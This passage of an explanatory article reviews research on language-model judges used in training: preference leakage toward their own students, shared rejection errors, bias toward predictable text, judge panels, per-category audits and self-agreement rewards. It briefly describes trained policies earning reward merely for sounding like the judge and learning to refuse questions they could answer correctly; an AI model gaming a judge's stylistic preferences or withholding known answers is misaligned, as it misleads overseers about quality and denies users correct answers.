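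DeepSeek's judging prompt may strengthen this tendency, because V3 had to write its own answer and compare both responses with it. If V3 also wrote some of the candidate responses, which DeepSeek doesn't disclose, it may have chosen them too often.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor models trained on its own writing. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small Mistral model and a larger Qwen model on each set of responses, then had GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama judge the fine-tuned models against each other.

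They measured leakage by how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeded the average from both teachers:

leakage = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

If a student wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other student's teacher, the average is 50% and the leakage is 20%. The researchers then averaged the figures for the two students.

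Leakage averaged 23.6% over AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. It was close to zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama, so it doesn't affect every pair of judges. The team also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Writer of the training data | Leakage |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's responses | 19.3–22.3% |
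| A different model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but a different series | 2.8% |

The judges recognized their own students' responses no better than chance, so recognition doesn't explain the bias. Style and format explain part of it. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove either style or format reduced leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to below 10%.

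Leakage was much lower, 5.2%, when the teachers labeled pairs for DPO instead of writing the responses. V3 labeled preference pairs for R1 and also wrote or edited some of its fine-tuning examples, so R1 may have taken more of V3's style from those examples than from the pairs.

Leakage from V3 is unlikely to explain R1's high scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, since both used another company's model, GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge. The risk of leakage is greater for Olmo 3 Think, because Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses in its preference pairs and then scored its answers to chat prompts during reinforcement learning. Olmo may have earned some of that reward merely for sounding like Qwen.

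### Do similar judges make models more alike?

If many developers use judges with the same preferences, their models could converge on one way of writing. This is more likely if the judges also make the same mistakes, and Yue and Vance found that they often do. At the strict setting, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected it in 76 to 88% of cases.

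These figures need a baseline, because judges that strict reject about half of all right answers. If each judge rejected a share r of right answers independently, at least two of the other three would reject a given answer with probability

3r²(1 − r) + r³

For the Qwen policy's answers, r was about 0.47, so strictness alone would produce a 46% overlap in the judges' errors, compared with the 76 to 83% observed. For the Llama policy's answers, r was about 0.58, which gives 62%, compared with 79 to 88% observed. The judges clearly shared more errors than strictness alone would produce, but the raw percentages make the overlap look larger than it was.

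Judges may also share a bias toward predictable text. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that language model judges gave higher ratings than people did to text the judges could easily predict. Training against such a judge would favor familiar phrases over unusual ones, even if the unusual ones were just as good. In an extreme case reported by Kim and Choi, the judge's score was almost identical to the policy's own likelihood, so training made typical outputs more common at the expense of rare ones.

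Other results suggest that a shared judge matters less than shared training text. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier correctly identified which of three teachers had trained a student 82.4% of the time. The students had picked up a recognizable style, so developers who train on the same teacher's responses can expect their models to resemble each other. The low leakage with DPO suggests that a judge influences the model less when it only labels pairs.

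Judges could plausibly have made models from different developers more alike, but this is unproven, and none of these studies measured it. A direct test would train several base models against one judge and several others against different judges, then compare how varied each group's answers are.

### Judges from other families

Using a judge from another model family should reduce the problems that depend on the judge and the trained model being closely related. Kim and Choi detected no transfer of hidden traits from such judges, and leakage was lowest between distantly related models. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels with judges from several families, though they didn't test such a panel.

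A panel is much less useful against errors that its members share. Yue and Vance trained policies on the majority vote of five judges from different developers, at the same strict setting. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve right answers about former states. The policies then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known, about as many as with a single judge.

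A panel might still help if developers made it less strict, because it separated right from wrong answers better than its members did. When the researchers relaxed the panel until it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did at a middle setting, it rejected two to four of the twelve answers, while the single judges rejected four to eight. They didn't train a policy with the relaxed panel.

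### Checking rejections by category

A developer can look for a judge's blind spots before training by having people check a sample of the untrained model's answers, then counting how often the judge rejects right ones in each category. Yue and Vance tested whether these counts predict which kinds of right answers a policy will stop giving. The strict judges had rejected 62% of Llama's confident, right answers to training questions of the form "In what country is X?". Policies trained with those judges refused to answer 83% of the new questions of this kind that Llama had answered confidently and correctly. The share was 42% for policies trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key.

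The count also worked without human labels. When it included every answer that the untrained model gave in at least 31 of 32 samples, right or wrong, the ranking of the categories barely changed. For open-ended requests, where the answers never match, people would still have to check the answers.

The categories have to be narrow enough to reveal blind spots. Capitals had the lowest rejection rate of the ten categories, 18%, because most of the training questions were about familiar countries, and that average hid the blind spot for former states. The count also stopped predicting which categories a policy would refuse most when the judge was as lenient as the answer key. At that setting, two of four judges still caused Llama to lose about 40% of former-state capitals. A developer therefore also needs to break down refusals by category after training.

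### Rewarding the model's own agreement

For factual questions, developers may not need a judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". The trained model therefore can't inherit an outside judge's opinions about different kinds of question.

Policies trained this way scored an average of 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale than those trained with the answer key, across six combinations of model and dataset. They refused to answer questions about 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known, compared with 82% and 98% after training with the strict Qwen judge.

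Training a model on its own agreement fails when the model is confidently wrong. Qwen scored 3.4 points below the answer key on one dataset, where answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were right 47% of the time. Requiring 27 matches closed the gap, but choosing that threshold requires a sample of labeled questions. A strong judge can also do better. Policies trained with Sonnet as the judge scored an average of 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own agreement, and they kept the capitals.

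Agreement is also hard to define for the requests that made a learned reward necessary. If a model wrote 32 condolence letters, each would be different, so there would be no majority answer to reward.
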